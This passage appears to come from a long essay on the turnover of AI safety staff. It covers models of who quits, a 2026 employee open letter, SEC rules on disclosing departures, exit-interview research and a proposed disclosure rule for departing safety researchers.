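In the model, policies lie on a line, with current policy at 0. Suppose a moderate official wants to move policy to 0.5, an extreme official wants 1.5, and a hostile president moves it to −0.2. Both officials lose 0.2 by staying, because policy has moved equally far away from each of them. Suppose also that there is an even chance that the next president will be friendly and want 0.75. The extreme official would welcome such a large move and work hard to get an even larger one. The moderate would gain less, partly because 0.75 is further than she wants to go. In the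 model, the chance to serve the next president is worth about 0.25 to the extreme official and about 0.06 to the moderate. Only the first figure exceeds the 0.2 loss from staying, so the extreme official waits and the moderate quits.

A few moderates are an exception. When a president on their own side adopts a policy that goes too far for them, they may stay in the hope of writing a milder one later. Most moderates in that position leave too, and after power has changed hands several times, the agencies are left with extremists and slackers. These departures do little harm to the president who drove the moderates out. They mostly hurt a later president from the other party, for whom the moderates would have worked hard.

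The result depends heavily on the assumption that each step away from an official's ideal policy hurts equally. If each further step hurts more than the last, a hostile policy would hurt the extreme official more than the moderate, and she might leave too.

The evidence on turnover supports only part of the model. Cameron and de Figueiredo cite studies that found more civil servants left after the presidency changed party, particularly those at the top and those whose views differed most from the new president's. They also cite a report that more than half of the career diplomats in the two highest ranks left the State Department in 2017, while the lower ranks shrank by 17%. Policy disputes plausibly push senior people out, since they are closest to the decisions, but many of them could also retire. Three senior scientists and managers who left the Environmental Protection Agency that year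 had worked there or elsewhere in government for 33 to 40 years.

The finding about views seems to contradict the model, in which the officials furthest from the president are the ones who wait. They are compatible if the studies mainly compared the president's opponents with his supporters, because opponents also leave more often in the model. A proper test would compare mild opponents with fierce ones in the same agency. Until then, the claim that moderates leave first is plausible but has little direct support.

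It is also uncertain how far the reasoning applies to an AI company. Civil servants know when the next election is, but a safety researcher doesn't know when, or whether, her chief executive will be replaced. When OpenAI's board removed Altman in 2023, he returned within days. That makes waiting less attractive. But the most worried researchers may be waiting for something else, such as a new law, a serious accident, or a model so powerful that managers have to listen.

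### What a safety team loses

Which members a team loses matters a great deal. If ten researchers were asked to estimate the chance that their company's next model will cause a disaster, three might answer 40%, four 10% and three 2%.

| Who leaves | Average estimate of those who remain |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 17% |
| The three most worried | 7% |
| The four in the middle | 21% |
| The three least worried | 23% |

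If the most worried leave, as Hirschman's argument suggests, the team's average risk estimate falls by more than half, even though nobody has changed their mind and the model is no safer. Managers who ask the team for its opinion will hear that the risk has become acceptable. An outsider should therefore be careful with claims that the current safety staff are comfortable, particularly after a wave of departures. Asking staff who have been there throughout whether their own estimates have changed would be more informative.

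If those in the middle leave, as in the civil service model, the team's average level of concern hardly changes, but the team is left with three people who are very frightened and three who are hardly concerned. The frightened ones may find it harder to win arguments, since managers can choose which half of the team to believe. Researchers in the middle are also useful because when someone who normally approves launches asks for a delay, a manager has reason to think that this launch is different.

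Losing its least worried members may improve a team's safety work if they were approving tests too easily. But if the remaining members object to every launch, their objections soon become predictable and easy to dismiss, like those of Johnson's official dissenter. The team also loses the people best placed to find mistakes in its arguments.

### Whether departures quieten those who remain

When a critic leaves, the company loses at least that critic's voice. Hirschman worried about this with the Nigerian railways, because the shippers who would have complained loudest had switched to trucks. It is less clear that a departure makes other people quieter.

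Colleagues can learn opposite lessons from the same resignation. If Ines finds a good job within a week, they may realize that they could too, and that they can back their own complaints with a threat to leave. If her managers hardly notice she has gone, they may conclude that the company doesn't need testers, and stop arguing. In the game, the first lesson is about *E* and the second is about *L*.

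East Germany is the best-known case of people with a new way out learning that those in power depended on them. In May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way to leave for the first time since 1961. Clark and colleagues argue that this turned a population that had seemed loyal into protesters, and that the government's eventual surrender revealed how much it had needed them. Unlike a state, an AI company can start recruiting replacements the day after people leave, so its staff may well learn that it can manage without them.

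Research on workplaces does not settle how exit affects voice. The restaurant study by McClean and colleagues examined the reverse, whether voice leads to exit. Studies of turnover contagion suggest that one departure makes others more likely, and each one removes another person who might have spoken up. That would weaken voice even if those who stayed spoke up as much as before.

Hirschman seems to be right that a team becomes quieter when its critics leave without a word. But the colleagues who remain may speak up more after a public resignation, at least for a while and if their employer tolerates it. In the clearest recent example from AI, Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly supported Coxon under their own names soon after he resigned. His statement gave them something to agree with, which a quiet resignation would not have done.

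### "Pacing the Frontier": arguing without leaving

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter, let many AI company employees speak out publicly without having to resign. It appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The signers wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that work.

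The AI staff who signed the letter wanted to make sure that slowing down would be possible later, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They appealed to a government because, according to the letter, every company and country is under pressure not to slow down by itself. Experts told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that companies also want a neutral body to verify that everyone is following the same rules.

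Reports give different numbers of signatures for the *Pacing the Frontier* letter because the count kept rising. It was 1,134 on the first day, 1,224 when thezvi wrote about the letter the next day, and 1,324 on 2 August (Willison, 2026). A copy of the list that akrolsmir made on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

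Almost a quarter of those first 1,134 signers (267) were anonymous, even though both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Some may have signed before they knew their employer's position, and others may dislike publicity. Still, if so many people hide their names when their own chief scientist has signed, an outsider shouldn't expect many to sign something their employer opposes.

The list offers a rough check on whether the departures of 2024 left OpenAI with a quieter staff. According to Andrew Trask's count, which thezvi reproduces, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, against 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Some of OpenAI's former safety staff signed as employees of other companies, including Leike, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov at Anthropic and John Schulman at Thinking Machines. But if all 14 people in Daniel Kokotajlo's count had stayed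 at OpenAI and signed there, its share would have risen only from 3.3% to 3.5%. The gap between the companies must have other causes, such as whom each one attracts and how openly its leaders supported the letter. The staff totals come from LinkedIn and include people in sales and other jobs far from research.

The companies responded quickly to the letter. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work, and Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Meta declined to comment. Altman said in a podcast interview on the day the letter appeared that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". A week later, in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), Congressman Gottheimer backed the letter and called for mandatory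 rules.

This much agreement is impressive, but it is weak evidence that employees can sway an employer that disagrees with them, because the signers asked the government for something their companies also wanted. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes leaders who increasingly think a slowdown may become necessary but believe that no company can afford to slow down alone. In that prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI and Anthropic gave up nothing by agreeing with the signers. A letter asking them to postpone their next launch would have been a much harder test of employees' influence.

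Getting so many people to sign required milder wording. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, accused the signers of "softpedaling". He thought phrases like "emerging risks" let the public think of hacking when many signers meant extinction. thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it, arguing that a blunter letter would have had fewer and less senior signers. Some signers went further in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and had to slow down to survive. Two others made requests that an employer could accept or refuse: Schulman wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved, and Jason Wolfe of OpenAI asked for more openness about how companies train their models and use them internally.

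Coxon is also on the letter's first-day list of signatories, but he resigned six weeks later, so a collective letter was evidently not enough for him. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that mentions the resignation alongside Amodei's September essay, though Amodei had already signed the letter in July.

### Questions for an employee who is deciding

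1. **Does someone with the power to fix the problem know about it?** If nobody senior has received a specific request in writing, make one before doing anything else. What decides this is whether the managers have refused or have never been asked.
2. **Would the company lose more by losing you than by giving way, and does it believe you would go?** If the answer is no, look for colleagues who would act with you, since a group may have leverage that none of its members has.
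3. **What would your replacement do differently?** The benefit of staying is the difference between the two of you. It is large if you have rare skills or unusual access, and small if a capable person would take the job next month.
4. **What have you changed so far, and what result would make you leave?** Choose the result and a date now. If the date passes and you find yourself choosing another, you are probably staying out of hope.
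5. **If you leave, do you know something that outsiders could act on?** If so, and the harm is close, there is a strong case for leaving publicly. If you have only a general worry that others have already expressed, a quiet departure loses little, and you can still speak later.
6. **Can you explain it without exposing secrets or private conversations, and can you afford the consequences?** A lawyer who has read your contract can answer part of this. Your savings and the colleagues you would leave behind decide the rest, including whether to speak now or wait.

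## Getting departing staff to state their reasons: disclosure rules and exit interviews

Most people who leave a job can choose whether to explain why. American securities law requires listed companies to report certain departures, and many employers hold exit interviews. Both are meant to get reasons more reliably, but research on them shows how often the real reason still goes unstated, and what a rule for AI developers would have to do differently.

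### What listed companies must report

Companies publicly traded in the United States report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form 8-K, normally within four business days. Item 5.02 of the form covers directors and senior officers, and Item 4.01 covers outside auditors.

| Who leaves | What the company must report | Must it mention a disagreement? |
|---|---|---|
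| Director, because of a disagreement | Date, committee seats, brief description of the circumstances | Yes |
| Director, for any other reason | The fact and the date | No |
| Senior officer | The fact and the date | No |
| Auditor | Whether it resigned or the company dismissed it, and any serious criticism in its recent reports | Yes, and it must also say if there was none |

The rule for directors applies when a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's "operations, policies or practices" and an executive officer knew of the disagreement. If the director wrote to the company about the circumstances, the company must publish the letter. It must also show her its own account by the day it files, and publish any reply from her within two business days of receiving it.

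The right to answer matters because without it investors would have only the company's version, as one such reply, filed as *Exhibit 17* to a company's report, shows. The writer complained of having had "only a few hours to review" the draft and consult a lawyer. The writer also disputed the order of events, saying the company had announced the termination before anyone asked for a resignation.

The auditor rule is usefully stricter than the director rule because it doesn't let a company leave out the subject of disagreements. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, a company has to report whether it had certain serious disagreements with the auditor in the past two financial years. Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure* reminds companies to answer even if there were none, and to file a letter in which the auditor agrees or disagrees with their account. A company that falsely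 denies a dispute therefore has to do so in a statement the auditor can contradict.

### How rarely companies report a disagreement

In *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, Eckstein and Granov (2024) examined 54,404 Form 8-K filings from 2016 to 2024 by the companies then in the S&P 500. They found 3,825 resignations by directors and senior executives. The companies attributed only four of these, about 0.1%, to a disagreement.

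Those four cases involved 12 directors. Six left the pipeline company Williams together in 2016 after failing to remove its chief executive, and four left the laboratory supplier Bio-Rad in 2017. One left the electricity company PG&E, and one left the pharmacy chain Walgreens. Counting 12 people instead of four cases raises the share to about 0.3%.

The 0.1% figure probably understates how often directors' disputes are disclosed. The 3,825 resignations include executives, for whom the company doesn't have to give a reason, and the sample omits firms that had failed or dropped out of the index. Eckstein and Granov cite an earlier study by Bar-Hava and colleagues in which companies disclosed a disagreement in about 1.6% of cases between 2004 and 2012. The true rate may therefore be several times higher, but it is still very low.

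A legal duty seems to bring some disputes into the open. Until August 2004, a company had to describe a disagreement only if the departing director asked it to. *Boardroom brawls* (Agrawal and Chen, 2017) covers resignations over disputes before and after the rule changed. An early version of its sample had 168 resignations from 1995 to 2006, more than 42% of them in the last two years (Dewally and Peck, 2010, *Upheaval in the Boardroom*). That is about 35 a year in 2005 and 2006, compared with about 10 a year before. Some of the increase may be due to the accounting scandals of the period, which gave directors more to argue about and more reason to leave.

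### How companies avoid the word "disagreement"

A company can decide that a dispute falls outside the disclosure rule. In 2006 Thomas Perkins resigned from the board of Hewlett-Packard over its chairman's investigation of boardroom leaks. The company reported his departure without the reason because it considered the dispute to be with the chairman rather than the company. The SEC rejected that reading in 2007. Under its current guidance, objecting to how a board handles a suspected leak, and to its decision to ask a director to resign, counts as a disagreement about operations, policies or practices.

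Companies can also dispute that a disagreement caused a director to leave. When Peter Thiel left Meta's board in 2022, Meta reported only that he would not stand for re-election. Later news reports described his frustration with the company's spending on the metaverse, its virtual reality project, and Eckstein and Granov treat the filing as a failure of disclosure. They may be right, but a director can dislike a strategy and leave for another reason. The rule applies only if the disagreement caused the departure, which outsiders can seldom prove.

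A company can sometimes drop a critical director without reporting it on Form 8-K at the time. Under SEC guidance, a board that decides not to renominate a director has not "removed" her, so the company has to file only if she responds by resigning or refusing to stand for re-election.

A company that admits to a disagreement can describe it vaguely. Bio-Rad wrote that its four directors had disagreed with management about "executive personnel and corporate governance matters", which could mean anything from a dispute over one manager's pay to an attempt to replace the chief executive.

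Eckstein and Granov also suspect companies of choosing their verbs to soften the news. They found that 293 of the 500 companies used at least three different expressions for departures, such as "resign", "retire" and "leave". This is weak evidence, because a careful company would use different words for a 72-year-old who retires and a 50-year-old who resigns.

The SEC can check when a director resigned more easily than why. *Director Resignations* (2025), a post on a securities law website, describes how SEC staff questioned Klotho Neurosciences about a filing made on 30 August 2024. The company had first dated a director's resignation 25 August, which would have made the filing a day late, but replied that it had since clarified the date. Staff could raise that question just by comparing dates, but to challenge a claim that a director left to spend more time with her family, they would need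 her emails or her cooperation.

A departing director may not want to state her reasons. Eckstein and Granov found that directors who resign in protest risk a reputation as troublemakers and may lose future board seats. In two 2013 cases, *Puda Coal* and *Fuqi*, a court in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, also suggested that directors could be personally liable for quitting a company in trouble. If a director writes down exactly what was wrong when she leaves, her account may be used as evidence in a lawsuit against her.

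### What happens after a director or auditor leaves

Dewally and Peck studied 52 announcements of resignations by outside directors (those with no other tie to the company) between 1990 and 2003. They put 26 in a "busy" group, whose members mentioned other work, health or family, and 26 in a "conflict" group. About 17 of the "conflict" announcements mentioned uncooperative management, an investigation or lawsuit, or poor results, but the group also included two in which the director was selling shares and about seven in which the director gave no reason.

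The researchers counted the silent announcements as conflicts partly because investors reacted badly to them. Share prices fell by an average of 1% over two days, after adjusting for market movements. But the median fall was only 0.05%, so a typical silent resignation hardly moved the price, and a few large drops account for most of the average.

Across the whole conflict group, share prices fell by about 3.1% over three days, then outperformed the market over the next six months. These companies also changed their top managers more often. Dewally and Peck conclude that public criticism pushed boards to act. They acknowledge that the shares might have recovered anyway after a bad period, and that the directors might have left because they saw the changes coming.

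The recovery may also have been weaker than it looks. Seven companies, all in the conflict group, stopped trading within six months. Only two had been taken over, and the others included firms that went bankrupt or that the SEC pursued for overstating revenue. The researchers assumed that each company's shares matched the market after it stopped trading.

Directors who left without a press announcement were mostly about 65 and retiring, from companies whose results were improving. This suggests that a quiet departure most likely has an ordinary cause, at least when the person is of retirement age.

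Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015) looked for warning signs in unexplained departures in a much larger study, *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, which covered 7,154 departures of independent directors from 1999 to 2010. They used each director's age, other jobs, attendance and company performance to estimate her chance of staying another year. If that chance was above 75%, they classed her departure as a surprise. About 30% of departures were surprises.

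Companies did worse after surprise departures. The chance that a company would restate its accounts because of irregularities, normally 1.57% in a year, rose by about 0.4 percentage points. The chance of a shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud rose by 0.9 points from 3.78%. The chance of at least one of these events, a very bad acquisition, or a sudden fall in the share price rose from 18.8% to about 22%. The researchers found no increase after expected departures.

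This result shows that a single unexplained departure can be informative, but only slightly. Of 100 companies that unexpectedly lost a director, about 22 would have a bad event in the following year, but about 19 would have had one anyway. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.2, in the terms used for the AI departures.

The researchers also asked whether directors leave because they see trouble coming or their departure causes the trouble. They looked at 124 directors who had died in office, since a death removes a director without reflecting her opinion of the company. Bad events did not become more common after these deaths, which suggests that the other directors had left because they expected trouble. The test is weak, though, because chance could easily hide an effect of the size they were looking for. About 23 of the 124 companies would have had a bad event anyway, and an effect as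 large as the one after surprise departures would add only about four.

Auditors have less incentive than directors to leave for personal reasons, because an accounting firm that resigns gives up a paying client. In *Litigation Risk and Auditor Resignations* (1997), Krishnan and Krishnan found that companies whose auditors had resigned faced a higher risk of lawsuits than companies that had dismissed theirs. Shu's *Auditor Resignations: Clientele Effects and Legal Liability* (2000) also linked resignations to clients' growing legal exposure. Companies have to report who ended the relationship, so investors learn something even if neither side explains why. For employees, the equivalent would be an honest record of whether each person resigned, was dismissed or moved to another team.

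### What people say in exit interviews

Employers usually ask departing staff for their reasons in private, where an honest answer won't hurt the share price, but the answers are still unreliable. *A Study of Exit Interviews* (Zarandona and Camuso, 1985) compared what people said when they left with what they said 18 months later.

| Main reason for leaving | At the exit interview | 18 months later |
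|---|---|---|
| Salary and benefits | 38% | 12% |
| Supervision | 4% | 24% |

Pay is a safe reason to give for leaving because it offends nobody and a manager can't easily argue with it. A complaint about a supervisor may reach that supervisor, who may also be writing the employee's reference. After 18 months the employee has settled into another job and has less to fear. The change in the answers fits this explanation well, since blame moved from pay to supervisors.

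Comparing the two sets of answers shows that the earlier ones can't be trusted, but the later ones may be wrong too. Someone who now earns more may forget how much her old salary bothered her, and she may simplify a story about a bad boss each time she tells it. Her opinion may also change after she hears what became of her former team.

What departing staff say also depends on who asks. In a 1975 study of professionals who had resigned, Hinrichs compared company interviews, interviews by an outside consultant and questionnaires. People were more critical of their employer when speaking to the consultant than to the company. An outsider can't block a reference or rehiring, and has no old friend in management to protect.

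*Motivation for and Prevention of Honest Responding in Exit Interviews and Surveys* (Giacalone, Knouse and Montagliani, 1997) implies by its title that removing the fear of reprisal may not be enough to get honest answers, because people also need a reason to be honest. Departing employees gain nothing from improving a workplace they are leaving, unless they care about the colleagues who remain or believe somebody will act on their answers. This resembles the finding that people keep quiet both from fear and because they think speaking up is futile.

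Departing staff have some grounds for thinking it futile to tell employers their reasons. In *Making Exit Interviews Count* (2016), Spain and Groysberg report that fewer than a third of surveyed executives whose companies held exit interviews could name a specific action that had followed from one. Only about 1% used outside consultants to conduct the interviews, and most left them to the personnel department.

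Safety researchers who still worry about the danger after they leave have more reason than most departing employees to be honest, but they have few other employers to choose from, which gives them a reason to hold back. If safety staff say in exit interviews that they are leaving an AI developer for better pay, the developer learns very little about why they are leaving.

### Which departures AI developers have to report now

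Anthropic has been subject to the SEC's rules on departures since its shares began trading in November 2026. It must report when a director leaves, or when its chief executive, president, or principal financial, accounting or operating officer does. The same applies to any "named executive officer", an executive whose pay it must disclose individually.

The disclosure rules cover very few people. Palazzolo (2026), in a profile for The Information, lists seven directors at Anthropic and puts its staff at about 3,000. Even if the rules cover 15 people, that is equivalent to one employee in 200. The duty to describe a disagreement applies only to the directors. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team, and Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, did not hold jobs that the rules cover. A head of alignment research would be covered only if that person also sat on the board or was among the named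 executives, and for a named executive the company would have to give only a date.

The number of executives whose departures must be reported may shrink further. Compensation Advisory Partners' *SEC Proposes Significant Reduction in Executive Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026) describes a plan to let "non-accelerated filers" name three executives instead of five. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares, puts the company in that class, where newly listed companies normally start. If the SEC adopts the plan and Anthropic still qualifies, up to two more executives could leave without a report.

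The rules also don't mention the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in choosing its directors. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders will keep control for a long time and that, with the employees, they can overrule the trust. If a trustee resigned over this, the reason would be important to investors, but Item 5.02 alone would not require Anthropic to report it.

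If OpenAI's shares had been listed in November 2023, the disclosure rules would have required it to describe any disagreement over its operations, policies or practices that led a director to resign after Altman returned as chief executive. If a director left for another reason, it would have had to report only the departure and its date. Ilya Sutskever was no longer on the board when he quit the company in May 2024. As chief scientist he might have counted as a named executive, but OpenAI would then have had to report only his departure and its date. It would not have had to report the departures of Jan Leike and the researchers who followed him.

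State laws on advanced AI don't require developers to disclose why employees leave. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and it protects certain employees who report serious dangers. A resignation triggers none of those duties. New York's RAISE Act also centers on published frameworks and incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor might well ask why half of a safety team had left, but that is different from requiring the developer to report it.

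### A disclosure rule for safety staff

The most detailed proposal for better reporting of departures comes from company law. Eckstein and Granov want the SEC to specify what a company must disclose when a director leaves, apply the same requirements to senior executives and punish violations more often. They also want legal protection for directors who resign in protest in good faith. These changes would help when directors and senior executives leave listed companies, but most safety researchers are too junior to be covered, and some work for unlisted companies.

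AI-specific proposals have concentrated on testing models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. A rule on departures could begin by requiring each developer to publish, perhaps twice a year, how many safety staff it had at the start of the period and how many of them had since resigned, lost their jobs, moved to other work or stayed. Developers would count new arrivals separately. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to 16, but the numbers in all of these categories remained uncertain, and OpenAI could have quickly provided them.

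Companies would need a fixed definition of safety staff, or they could change who counts after a bad year. SB 53 already provides one, in its special whistleblower protections for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This definition would leave out some people whose objections matter, including Coxon, but a company could not easily contradict in public what it had told a court about whether an employee met it.

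Numbers would still not show why staff left. The auditor rule is a better model for finding out than the director rule, because it requires an answer even when there was no dispute. An outside body could ask every departing member of the safety staff whether, in the past two years, they raised a serious safety concern in writing that managers did not resolve. Others can check the answer because it concerns something the employee did, and the employee doesn't have to decide which of several motives made them leave. If the answer is yes, the interviewer can ask when the concern was raised and who received it.

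Confidential exit interviews by an outsider could reveal many more concerns than departing staff would publish. Suppose that 100 safety staff leave AI companies in a year, and that 25 of them had raised a concern that was never resolved. If 10% of the 25 would publish their concern, the public would hear of two or three cases. If 60% would tell a confidential interviewer, the interviewer would hear of 15. Even if 4% of the other 75 made an unfounded complaint, the interviewer would hear only three of those. These figures are invented, but exit interview research suggests that people tell an outsider more than they tell their employer.

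The interviewer should also interview each person again later. Eighteen months is a long time in AI, so six might be a better interval, with a third interview a year after that. If many people answered no as they left and yes six months later, the regulator would know that something had discouraged them from answering freely at first.

Some developers may soon have suitable interviewers on site. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as accepting embedded evaluators, outside specialists who would work inside the company to check its safety practices. They would understand a technical complaint and could ask to see the memo. But they would need the company's cooperation to do their daily work, so they should report what departing staff tell them to a regulator or another body that the company doesn't pay.

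### Objections to the idea

Privacy is the most serious difficulty for small teams. People leave jobs because of illness, divorce or a colleague's harassment, and nobody should have to tell the government such reasons. The question about written safety concerns avoids most of this problem, since a person who left to care for a parent can answer no without explaining why they left. But if two people leave a team of six and the company publishes that one of them had an unresolved concern, their colleagues will guess who it was. The regulator could combine several companies' answers before publishing them, or wait until at least ten people had left, but the public would then learn less about each company, and later.

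Developers would also worry about trade secrets, with some justification. An account of why a safety test failed could help a competitor build a similar model or a thief steal one. The interviewer would need those details and would have to keep them as securely as the company does. The public could still learn, without them, that several people had raised unresolved concerns. Information like William Saunders's account of weak security at OpenAI should have reached such an interviewer before it reached a Senate hearing.

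A company could still coach its staff by circulating a suggested answer, or by letting people know that anyone who reports an unresolved concern will not be welcome back. Lawyers have had two decades to learn how to describe a director's departure under the 2004 rule, and they would learn this one too. Asking for a dated document makes a scripted answer harder to give, because the interviewer can check whether the document exists. But managers who expect the question may discourage people from putting concerns in writing, so the interviewer would have to ask about that as well.

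Pressure on the person leaving is harder to remove. OpenAI's former exit agreements showed how much a company can threaten to take from someone who criticizes it. A law could make any contract unenforceable where it would stop a departing employee from answering the interviewer, and could ban employers from asking what she said. But it couldn't stop a manager from calling a friend at another company to advise against hiring her. She should therefore be free to decline the interview, and the regulator should publish how many people declined at each company. If nine out of ten people answer at one developer and three out of ten at another, the difference would be worth investigating.

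Publishing turnover figures could also lead companies to pay safety staff more to stay. That would be welcome if it kept experienced people in important jobs. But large payments that depend on staying might keep researchers who have stopped trying. Low turnover would then conceal neglect, and the interviewer would need to speak to some of the people who stayed.
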